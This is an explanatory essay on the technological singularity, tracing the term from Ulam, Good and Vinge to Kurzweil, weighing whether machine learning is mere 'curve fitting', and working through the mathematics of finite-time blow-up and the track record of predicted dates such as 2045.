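# The technological singularity: can it be dated, and can machine learning produce it?

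## What do "singularity" and "curve fitting" mean?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. In the usual account, people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine designs a better one, and soon nobody can understand the process. Some writers predict the year it will happen, most famously 2045. Sceptics answer that today's artificial intelligence cannot produce a singularity because it relies on machine learning, which is only "curve fitting", which means adjusting the numbers in a formula until its outputs match given data.

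Who is right depends a lot on what the two terms mean. Writers have used "singularity" for several different events since the 1950s. "Curve fitting" accurately describes one stage in building a modern AI system but applies only loosely to others.

### One word, several events

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of game theory and modern computing. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, in his own words rather than von Neumann's, and did not say when it took place. He attributed the change to technology in general and did not mention intelligent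 machines.

The British statistician I. J. Good described the core of a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), in which a good enough machine is put to work designing a better one and an "explosion" follows. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he sketched a path. The main problem would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's intelligence would then be mostly a matter of expense, and reaching a baby Newton's would take a little more money. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and cheaper successor. A footnote defines "explosive" fairly modestly, as far faster than anything before in any science. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

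Later writers quote the version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could presumably design something better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

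The first turn of this loop follows almost from the definition, but the later turns need the further premise that the difficulty of the next improvement does not grow faster than the machines' intelligence. The famous passage includes neither this premise nor any length of time for a turn of the loop.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces the term in print to his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, and reproduces a later interview in which he recalled first using it on a panel in 1982. Vinge compared the point at which people create intelligences greater than their own to the centre of a black hole, because nobody on this side can see what lies beyond it. He drew part of his evidence from writing science fiction. He wrote that realistic extrapolation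 to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that an author who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument and distinguished his own view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of "normal progress". Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity; without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. That intelligence need not be artificial. Computers might "wake up", but so might large networks together with their users, and close links between people and computers or advances in biology might also raise human intelligence beyond its old limit. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005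 or after 2030.

*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, hosted by the Kurzweil Library), describes the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, biological thinking merges with technology, so people are not left behind as they are in Good's version. The growth is exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by a constant factor in each equal stretch of time, and Kurzweil was explicit that the rates stay finite. History would appear to rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves.

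These differences matter most to anyone who wants a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted singularity talk into three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict when machines will cross a threshold. Vinge's holds that predicting what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart. Good's, which Yudkowsky shared, holds that each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a chain reaction. Yudkowsky thought that the mild forms of these views support one another and that the strong forms contradict one another. Extending today's hardware trend past the first smarter-than-human machine to describe 2099 assumes that the machine won't change the trend. Vinge's and Good's schools both reject this assumption. If either is right, a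 smooth curve could at best predict when the process starts.

By 2026 the word's meaning had shifted towards that start. In July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) disputed his remark in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. In August Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. Introducing the text of a speech he gave at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought it evident that the early stages had begun, and pointed to AI that works at the frontier of science, sometimes on its own (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*).

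Vinge's horizon requires much more than a beginning of this kind. AI that made AI research somewhat faster would meet the definition in Axios even if the process later slowed down and remained fully understandable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubts that there will be a single moment, because intelligence has many dimensions and progress along them is uneven.

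### Three claims that travel together

People who predict a singularity usually claim that machines will surpass people, that each improvement in the machines will then lead to further improvement, and that we can predict when this will happen. Each of these claims can be true even if the next is false.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, accepts the first claim but rejects the second. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years but no runaway improvement. One of his reasons is that a machine could keep improving itself forever without becoming very much better. If its ability starts at 1 and each gain is half the size of the one before, it adds 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the total approaches 2 but never passes it. Walsh's forecast also shows that a predicted date for superhuman AI is not necessarily a date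 for an intelligence explosion.

Surpassing people can itself mean different things. Vinge distinguished a mind that only runs faster than a human one from a mind of a better kind, and wondered whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Walsh used the dog example to argue against the singularity. He argued that faster chips do not bring intelligence by themselves, just as a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess.

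Vinge came close to describing a runaway without a date. He thought the event that set it off would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might only have been tweaking some parameters. Nobody can calculate the date of such an accident beforehand, even if they are sure it will happen. Vinge based his own window largely on the trend in computer hardware, which is a much stronger reason to expect powerful enough equipment by a certain year than to expect the discovery that makes use of it.

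### From four points to billions of weights

Four points are enough to show what curve fitting is. Let x take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let the measured values of y be 2, 3, 5 and 6. No straight line passes through all four points, so the task is to find the line y = ax + b that comes closest. The method of least squares scores a line by adding up its squared misses:

L = (2 − a − b)² + (3 − 2a − b)² + (5 − 3a − b)² + (6 − 4a − b)²

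The line y = x + 1 passes through the first two points and misses each of the other two by 1, so L = 2. The line with the lowest L is y = 1.4x + 0.5. It misses the points by 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the squares of these misses add up to 0.20. In machine learning, a score like L that measures how badly a formula matches the data is called the loss.

For a straight line, algebra gives the best a and b directly. More complicated formulas rarely allow that, so engineers use gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in steps to reduce the loss. The method also works for the line. If a and b both start at 0, the loss is 74. Calculus shows that the loss changes at a rate of −94 as a increases and −32 as b increases. Both rates are negative, so raising both numbers lowers the loss. Raising each by a hundredth of the size of its rate, to a = 0.94 and b = 0.32, reduces the loss to 8.3. A second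 step, with recalculated rates, brings it to 1.1, and a third brings it to 0.30. After that it falls slowly towards 0.20.

A neural network is a much longer formula. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. A large language model has billions of weights, whereas the line had only two adjustable numbers. Sceptics are still literally correct to call its training curve fitting, to the extent that it follows the same routine: compute the loss, find its rate of change with respect to every weight, move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat.

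Unlike a straight line, which can only multiply and add, a network with many layers can represent an enormous range of functions, including ones that carry out a procedure in several steps. The word "fitted" describes how the network's weights got their values, but it doesn't specify what the finished formula computes.

### How developers make a current model

Developers begin by training a network to predict text. They split a collection of writing and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so it is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over trillions of tokens. "Curve fitting" describes this stage well, because training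 adjusts the numbers in a formula to reduce its mismatch with given data. The "curve" is a function from a passage of text to a list of probabilities.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and its attempts are scored. In one form, developers fit a second network to people's judgements about which of two answers is better and use it to score the attempts, which is curve fitting again. In another, they use verifiable rewards, which are based on results a program can check, such as a correct proof or code that passes its tests. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and three of them pass. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is about 0.19. A common method makes each passing attempt more probable in proportion to how far it scores above the average (0.81), and each failing attempt less probable in proportion to how far it scores below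 (0.19).

Gradient descent still adjusts the model's parameters here, but there are no given points to match. The model generates its own data, which change as the model changes, and a rewarded attempt may be one that no person ever wrote down. Calling this "curve fitting" means broadening the phrase from "match these answers" to "adjust the numbers until the score goes up", which would also cover much of what people ordinarily call practice.

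The term "curve fitting" is even less apt when the model is used as an agent. A surrounding program lets the model run commands, search for documents or test code, adds the results to the model's input and calls it again, sometimes for hours. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so no fitting takes place, and the term describes only how one component of the system, the model, was trained. What the system achieves depends on those weights and also on results from the compiler or the experiment, which may contain information that was never in the training data.

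Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, expected it to start from a machine that learned. In 1962 he suggested that programming alone might not be enough, and that builders might need partly random networks which they would train like a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. In the abstract of his 1965 paper, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry". He was not describing gradient descent or today's networks.

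### The sceptical argument

Set out in steps, the case against a singularity from machine learning is short:

1. Machine learning is curve fitting.
2. Curve fitting cannot do X.
3. An intelligence explosion needs X.
4. Therefore machine learning cannot produce an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "curve fitting" means the same thing in the first two. The second condition is hard to meet. If the phrase means matching a fixed stock of human examples, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 is false of models that developers train with verifiable rewards. If it means any adjustment of numbers to improve a score, premise 1 is true, but premise 2 becomes a claim about everything such adjustment could ever produce, which needs separate evidence. Even a sound version of the argument would show only that curve fitting cannot produce runaway improvement. It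 would not rule out machines that surpass people, or Vinge's biological route.

Sceptics have offered three main candidates for X. One is causal reasoning. Data record which things go together, but a designer has to know what would happen if she changed something. The computer scientist Judea Pearl dismissed machine learning's achievements as curve fitting for this reason. Another candidate is novelty. The training examples don't include a machine better than any that now exists, so a system that can only return variations on its examples would never design one.

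The remaining candidate is self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers had written that once people produced a human-level AI by machine learning, they would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh saw no reason to expect this. He argued that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but this had not improved deep learning itself, and every advance in the algorithms had come from human effort. He added that people also find it much easier to improve at a particular task than to become better learners in general.

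That was a fair account of 2016. The systems Walsh discussed transcribed speech and identified objects, and neither skill helps in designing a learning algorithm. Writing and testing programs does help, so a model that does this work is closer to improving the learning algorithm than a speech recogniser was, though how much closer has to be measured.

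## Can growth run to infinity at a definite moment?

An equation could give a date for the singularity if some quantity in it became infinite at a finite time. Mathematicians also call such a time a singularity, and the term "mathematical singularity" distinguishes it from the technological one. Exponential growth has no mathematical singularity. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous within a century, but it is finite in every year, and no year stands out as the start of runaway growth. To reach infinity at a finite time, a quantity's percentage growth rate has to keep rising fast enough.

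### The formula for the date

Let A measure how capable AI systems are, and suppose that better systems do better AI research, so that the speed at which A grows depends on A itself. The standard equation for this is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed of growth, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r expresses how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 0, there is no feedback and A grows in a straight line. If r is 1/2, A eventually grows as the square of time. If r is 1, the speed is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed. The growth is then hyperbolic, meaning its percentage rate rises with A.

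The date comes from adding up waiting times. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r). Summing these times over every gain from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives, for r above 1,

t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

If r is greater than 1, the time needed to pass through each higher level shrinks quickly enough for infinitely many gains to fit into a finite period. If r is 1 or less, the times add up to infinity, so there is no date at which growth becomes infinite.

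With A₀ and k both equal to 1 and time in years, the formula reduces to 1/(r − 1). The singularity is then 5 years away if the exponent r is 1.2, 10 years away if it is 1.1, and 100 years away if it is 1.01, and it never comes if r is 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the same equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and remarked that the singularity recedes further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

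A forecaster would therefore need to know r very precisely, but r is hard to estimate from early data. In the example, A grows in its first year by a factor of 2.7 if r is 1, 2.9 if r is 1.1 and 3.1 if r is 1.2. An error of about ten per cent in measuring A could hide the difference between a singularity in five years and none at all. After four years the factors are 55, 165 and 3,125, which are easy to tell apart, but if r is 1.2 the singularity is then only one year away. Errors in k matter less. Doubling k halves the wait, but whether a singularity occurs at all does not depend on k, as long as k is positive.

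*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, because of this sensitivity, someone can be certain the singularity will come and still face an infinite average wait across the outcomes they consider possible. This can happen when they are sure that r is above 1 but cannot rule out values only just above it, because those values push the date so far away that they dominate the average. In one illustration, the median wait was about 17 months, but the chance of waiting more than ten years was 7%.

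Even if r were known exactly, the date would be uncertain if discoveries arrived at irregular intervals. Li and colleagues assumed an exponent of 1.39 and a starting pace of roughly one doubling every four and a half months. With perfectly smooth progress, capability then reaches infinity after 16.7 months. If progress consists of many 1% improvements that arrive at random, the date falls between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90% of cases. If it consists of a few breakthroughs that each double capability, that range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

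### Where the exponent comes from

Nothing so far says why r should be above 1. Recent models get it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for how research produces ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the steps. Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda) measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if it is less than 1, the speed less than doubles because some of them duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and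 amount of data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Nobody can make those gains again, and a larger β means that the remaining ones take more effort.

With a fixed number of human researchers this equation doesn't even produce exponential growth, because β is positive and the exponent on A is below 1. Automating the researchers changes that. If AI does the research, the amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which AI turns computing power into work, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

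dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

When A doubles, the research workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The remaining ideas are also harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.9 and each doubling takes 7% longer. Both pairs of values are plausible, and estimates from real research data are uncertain enough that r could be above or below 1.

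In this derivation A is the efficiency of AI, and Ord points out that the result is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That is reasonable if AI can already do every part of the research. If it can't, L = CA overstates the research labour, because adding more workers doesn't help with a necessary task that none of them can do. Tadepalli notes that adding up labour in this way implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

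### Solomonoff's date and its descendants

The best-known calculation of a date for runaway AI goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning. It usually appears in a simplified form, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes from Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers work on it. Now let AI systems that run on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months:

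2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The terms halve, as the gains do in Walsh's example, but here they are the waiting times between doublings, so speed doubles infinitely many times by the end of year four.

Whether and when a singularity occurs depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. If the first doubling took 2 years and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, the total would be 20 years. If the doublings took 2 years, 1 year, 2/3 of a year, 1/2 a year and so on, each would still be shorter than the last, but the total would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

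Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a more careful model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with 1 as its size at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

In the first equation, money buys researchers, and buys more of them as computers get cheaper. In the second, researchers make computers cheaper. Solomonoff chose the constant 0.173 so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years, the trend of his time. Together the equations imply that c eventually grows in proportion to its own square, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth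 as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually reach infinity. When an infinity turns up in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations are no longer valid near that point. The weakest part of his own equations was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. That decline had so far required a succession of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. He was willing to predict that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

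In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec tested how far he could weaken such a model before the singularity disappeared. In his model, computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster. He first assumed that each step in knowledge multiplies computer speed, which produced a singularity. He then conceded that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and assumed instead that the number of computers and the power of each rise only in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. To his surprise, this still produced a singularity. The singularity disappeared only when total computing power rose in simple proportion to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. He also noticed that part of one of his singular curves might be mistaken for an exponential.

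In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil showed that any exponent above 1 leads to infinite knowledge at a finite time. He wrote that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy, so he preferred an equation in which knowledge W grows at the rate W + W ln W. The logarithm represents the benefit each part of a network gets from the others. Under this equation, knowledge grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

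### Faster than exponential, without a date

Kurzweil's equation belongs to a kind of growth that the power law kA^r leaves out. With a power law, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it has a mathematical singularity. Ord shows that this is a product of the formula. Let the speed of growth be any positive function f(A). By the same adding-up of waiting times, the time to reach infinity is

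t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, and none if it isn't.

For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite. Substituting u = log A turns it into the integral of 1/u, which grows very slowly but without limit. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, so the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. It eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every moment. If f(A) is A(log A)² instead, the singularity returns, because the integral of 1/u² is finite.

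Ord thinks that A log A could describe real research if A counts AI researchers and each one contributes slightly more when there are more colleagues to learn from. He also admits that the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas get harder to find. This case would be minor on its own, but he has a stronger argument about time.

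### Every round takes time

A differential equation like dA/dt = kA^r assumes that feedback is instantaneous, so that even the smallest gain in capability immediately speeds up the next. Real improvement happens in rounds, because developers must design, train, test and deploy a model before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are short enough for a smooth curve to describe the howl well enough, but rounds of AI research can last months or years.

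With an exponent of 2, instantaneous feedback and a starting value of 1, A grows according to dA/dt = A² and reaches infinity after one year. If growth instead comes in steps, with A² added at the end of each year, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. A is still finite in any given year, because only finitely many rounds have come before it and each added a finite amount. This holds for any rule that sets the size of the gains.

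What can change it is shorter rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He proves that growth in rounds has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period;
- the gains add up to infinity, so that A passes every finite level.

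Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on. Those lengths add up to infinity, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. These lengths add up to about 100.6 years, while the gains still add up to infinity, so A has a singularity a little over a century after the start. A would grow slowly for nearly all of that century. After 90 years the total gain is only about 225, less than the one-year rounds of the previous example add in four years.

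A mathematical singularity therefore depends much more on how short the rounds become than on how much each round achieves, and any minimum generation time rules one out. If no round can be shorter than a week, ten years contain at most about 520 rounds, and A is finite after all of them. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the program that surrounds it, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for training the model take months to try out, and a successor to today's machines for printing chips could take decades to develop.

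Li and colleagues reached a matching result by keeping the continuous equation but adding a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Any delay, however short, removed the singularity and left double-exponential growth. With a three-month delay and their illustrative parameters, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. They caution that their proof does not cover a system that also has an instantaneous feedback channel.

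That exception has little physical relevance, because no process that involves computation is instantaneous. The practical question is how short a doubling can be. Suppose doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, but never less than one month. The first five are unchanged and finish after 46.5 months, and from then on speed doubles every month. At the end of year four, when the original series would have reached infinite speed, the machines are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast. The one-month minimum replaces the infinity with a very steep exponential, but the two histories hardly differ until the last few weeks before the supposed date. In this example, the formula's date still marks roughly when the smooth equation stops working and the minimum doubling time takes over.

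### What rising growth rates can show

A rising growth rate does not by itself imply that A will reach infinity at a definite date. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Someone who considers only the power law would wrongly conclude that r is above 1 and that the date can be calculated. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Compounding the monthly rates gives a factor of about 310 in the first year. The growth rate rises without limit, but both it and A are finite in every month.

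The mistake is easy to make because many models don't allow for the difference. Tadepalli defines an explosion as an acceleration in which each 1% rise in A keeps raising the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage. He notes that in his model this happens if and only if A becomes infinite in finite time. If the 10, 20, 30 series continues in the same way, it does not meet his definition, because its growth rate rises more and more slowly relative to A. A journalist or regulator who sees three months of acceleration cannot tell which kind it is.

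More months of data would help only up to a point, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. Whether growth is slow or fast now doesn't settle whether a singularity or a plateau will follow. Ord accepts that a measured exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but thinks we should also consider how the exponent is changing and how far generation times could still fall. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

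Even an observer with ideal information might learn late whether growth is heading for a singularity. Li and colleagues imagined someone who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and must choose between steady exponential growth and one specific accelerating alternative, with at most a 5% chance of error. If progress comes in 1% improvements, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If it comes in doublings, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months. Real observers don't know the starting pace, and they see product releases rather than the ideas behind them.

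### When only the measure becomes infinite

All of this assumes that A is a number. People don't agree on what intelligence is, and even those who agreed on how to rank AI systems might still disagree on the numbers. For example, the strength of chess programs has risen roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo scale, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity that determines the odds of winning. The same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

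Ord points out that a mathematical singularity survives this particular change of scale, because if A becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too. This is an advantage of the stricter idea, since whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on which of the two scales one picks.

Other changes of scale can make a singularity disappear, though. Engineers often measure how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. A system that fails once in 100 tasks averages 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails once in 1,000 averages 1,000. If the failure rate falls to zero on some date, the average time between failures becomes infinite on that date, but the success rate simply reaches 100%, so the infinity doesn't require anything physically impossible. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a similar infinity at the edge, which physicists later traced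 to the choice of coordinates. It also had an infinity at the centre that no choice of coordinates removes.

Ord applies this to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's test with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning from few examples or at continuing to learn on the job. It might also be slow, because the time horizon does not measure how fast a model works, and only faster work shortens the rounds of improvement. A curve of time horizons that goes to infinity in a certain year is therefore not a forecast that intelligence will become infinite that year.

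The same goes for efficiency, the quantity in the economic models. With unlimited computing power, current training methods might solve every problem whose answers a program can check. Ord doubts that this ability would automatically extend to work that a program can't check.

### How a finite explosion would end

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects a real infinity. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, because they limit how much a given amount of matter can compute. Growth could also stop well before those limits. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. Training data lack much of what people know but never write down. An explosion might stall even earlier because of some weakness in the system that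 started it. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

Ord expects two limits to take effect at different times, which gives an explosion four phases. At first people do the research, and A grows exponentially at their pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and A grows faster than exponentially. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, A grows exponentially again, now at machine speed. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. The third phase is exponential only if each round still multiplies A by the same factor, as Ord assumes. If each round only added a fixed amount, A would grow linearly in that phase.

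An explosion of this kind does not reach infinity at any date, but A does pass particular levels at definite dates, and these are less sensitive to the exponent. The table shows how many years A takes to reach each level, with A₀ and k equal to 1, as before, provided that neither limit has taken effect.

| Exponent r | A thousandfold increase | A millionfold increase | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
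| 0.9 | 10.0 | 29.8 | never |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5 |

A forecaster who cannot tell whether r is 1.0 or 1.1 does not know whether the mathematical singularity exists, but can still put the thousandfold increase between five and seven years away. The exponent matters more when the level is further off. Forecasting a finite level also requires a value for k and some reason to think that the ceiling is higher than that level.

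The ceiling on growth could be very high. Hutter argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching those limits would reasonably approximate a true singularity. Much less growth would be enough to overwhelm people. Ord observes that AI making research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, would deliver a decade of progress every year. To illustrate the hundredfold increase he considered, Solomonoff asked readers to imagine that relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear weapons, lasers and digital computers had all arrived in a single year.

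## Where do predicted dates come from, and how have they fared?

People who publish a date for the singularity usually get it by extending a trend in computer hardware, by fitting a curve that reaches infinity, or by making a best guess. Kurzweil got 2045, the best-known date, by extending a hardware trend.

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil dated the singularity by asking when the computing power that people manufacture would far exceed that of human brains. He did not look for a mathematical singularity, because he doubted that knowledge would literally become infinite. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from his book.

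Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending about $10¹² a year on computers. That spending is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which would bring a year's production to 10³⁵, a billion times the human total. He dated the singularity to this point rather than the early 2030s because he thought the earlier events would not yet expand intelligence deeply enough.

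AI Impacts finds the last step hard to follow. If factories produce the equivalent of every human brain each year from the early 2030s, it isn't clear why profound disruption would come only when they produce a billion times as much. The larger figure might mark a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but it doesn't correspond to a particular event.

The 2045 date also depends on hardware improving much faster than it did when Kurzweil wrote. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between about 2032 and 2045 takes 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 months to two years. At one doubling every two years, 30 doublings starting in about 2032 would take until about 2092. Kurzweil got the faster pace by assuming that the growth rate of computing itself grows exponentially, as a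 review of his book on the website Fourmilab explains.

Kurzweil's nearer-term predictions have held up better. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The Spectator, reviewing his later book, remarked that people once thought him wildly over-optimistic but that he now looks conservative beside much of Silicon Valley. In 2010, Kurzweil rated his predictions 86% accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

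Kurzweil's expectations for the economy have fared worst. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* found no acceleration in American growth between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during a housing bubble, and in 2021, during a recovery from recession. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

### Objections about software and demand

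Fast hardware is useless without the right software, which Kurzweil agreed was the more critical part. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never turned this progress into a time estimate or compared it with the pace of hardware, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

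Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the same step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that software as intelligent as a person requires a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes and much of the brain repeats the same patterns.

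Both sides assumed that human-level software would depend on brain science. Developers have since made much progress by training neural networks on text and then on rewards, without a settled theory of how people think. This makes the objection much weaker. It also means that Kurzweil's reason for expecting the software on time was wrong, even if his 2029 prediction turns out to be right.

In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin reissued his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The new subtitle puts superhuman AI, like fusion power, 20 years away. In his main argument, which also appears in *Singularity review repost* (2012), Quiggin grants that computers may improve a thousandfold in 20 years and describes two possible results. Computers might do the same things as before, very fast and almost free, and contribute less and less to economic growth. Or digital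 methods could take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each would then improve at the pace of computing.

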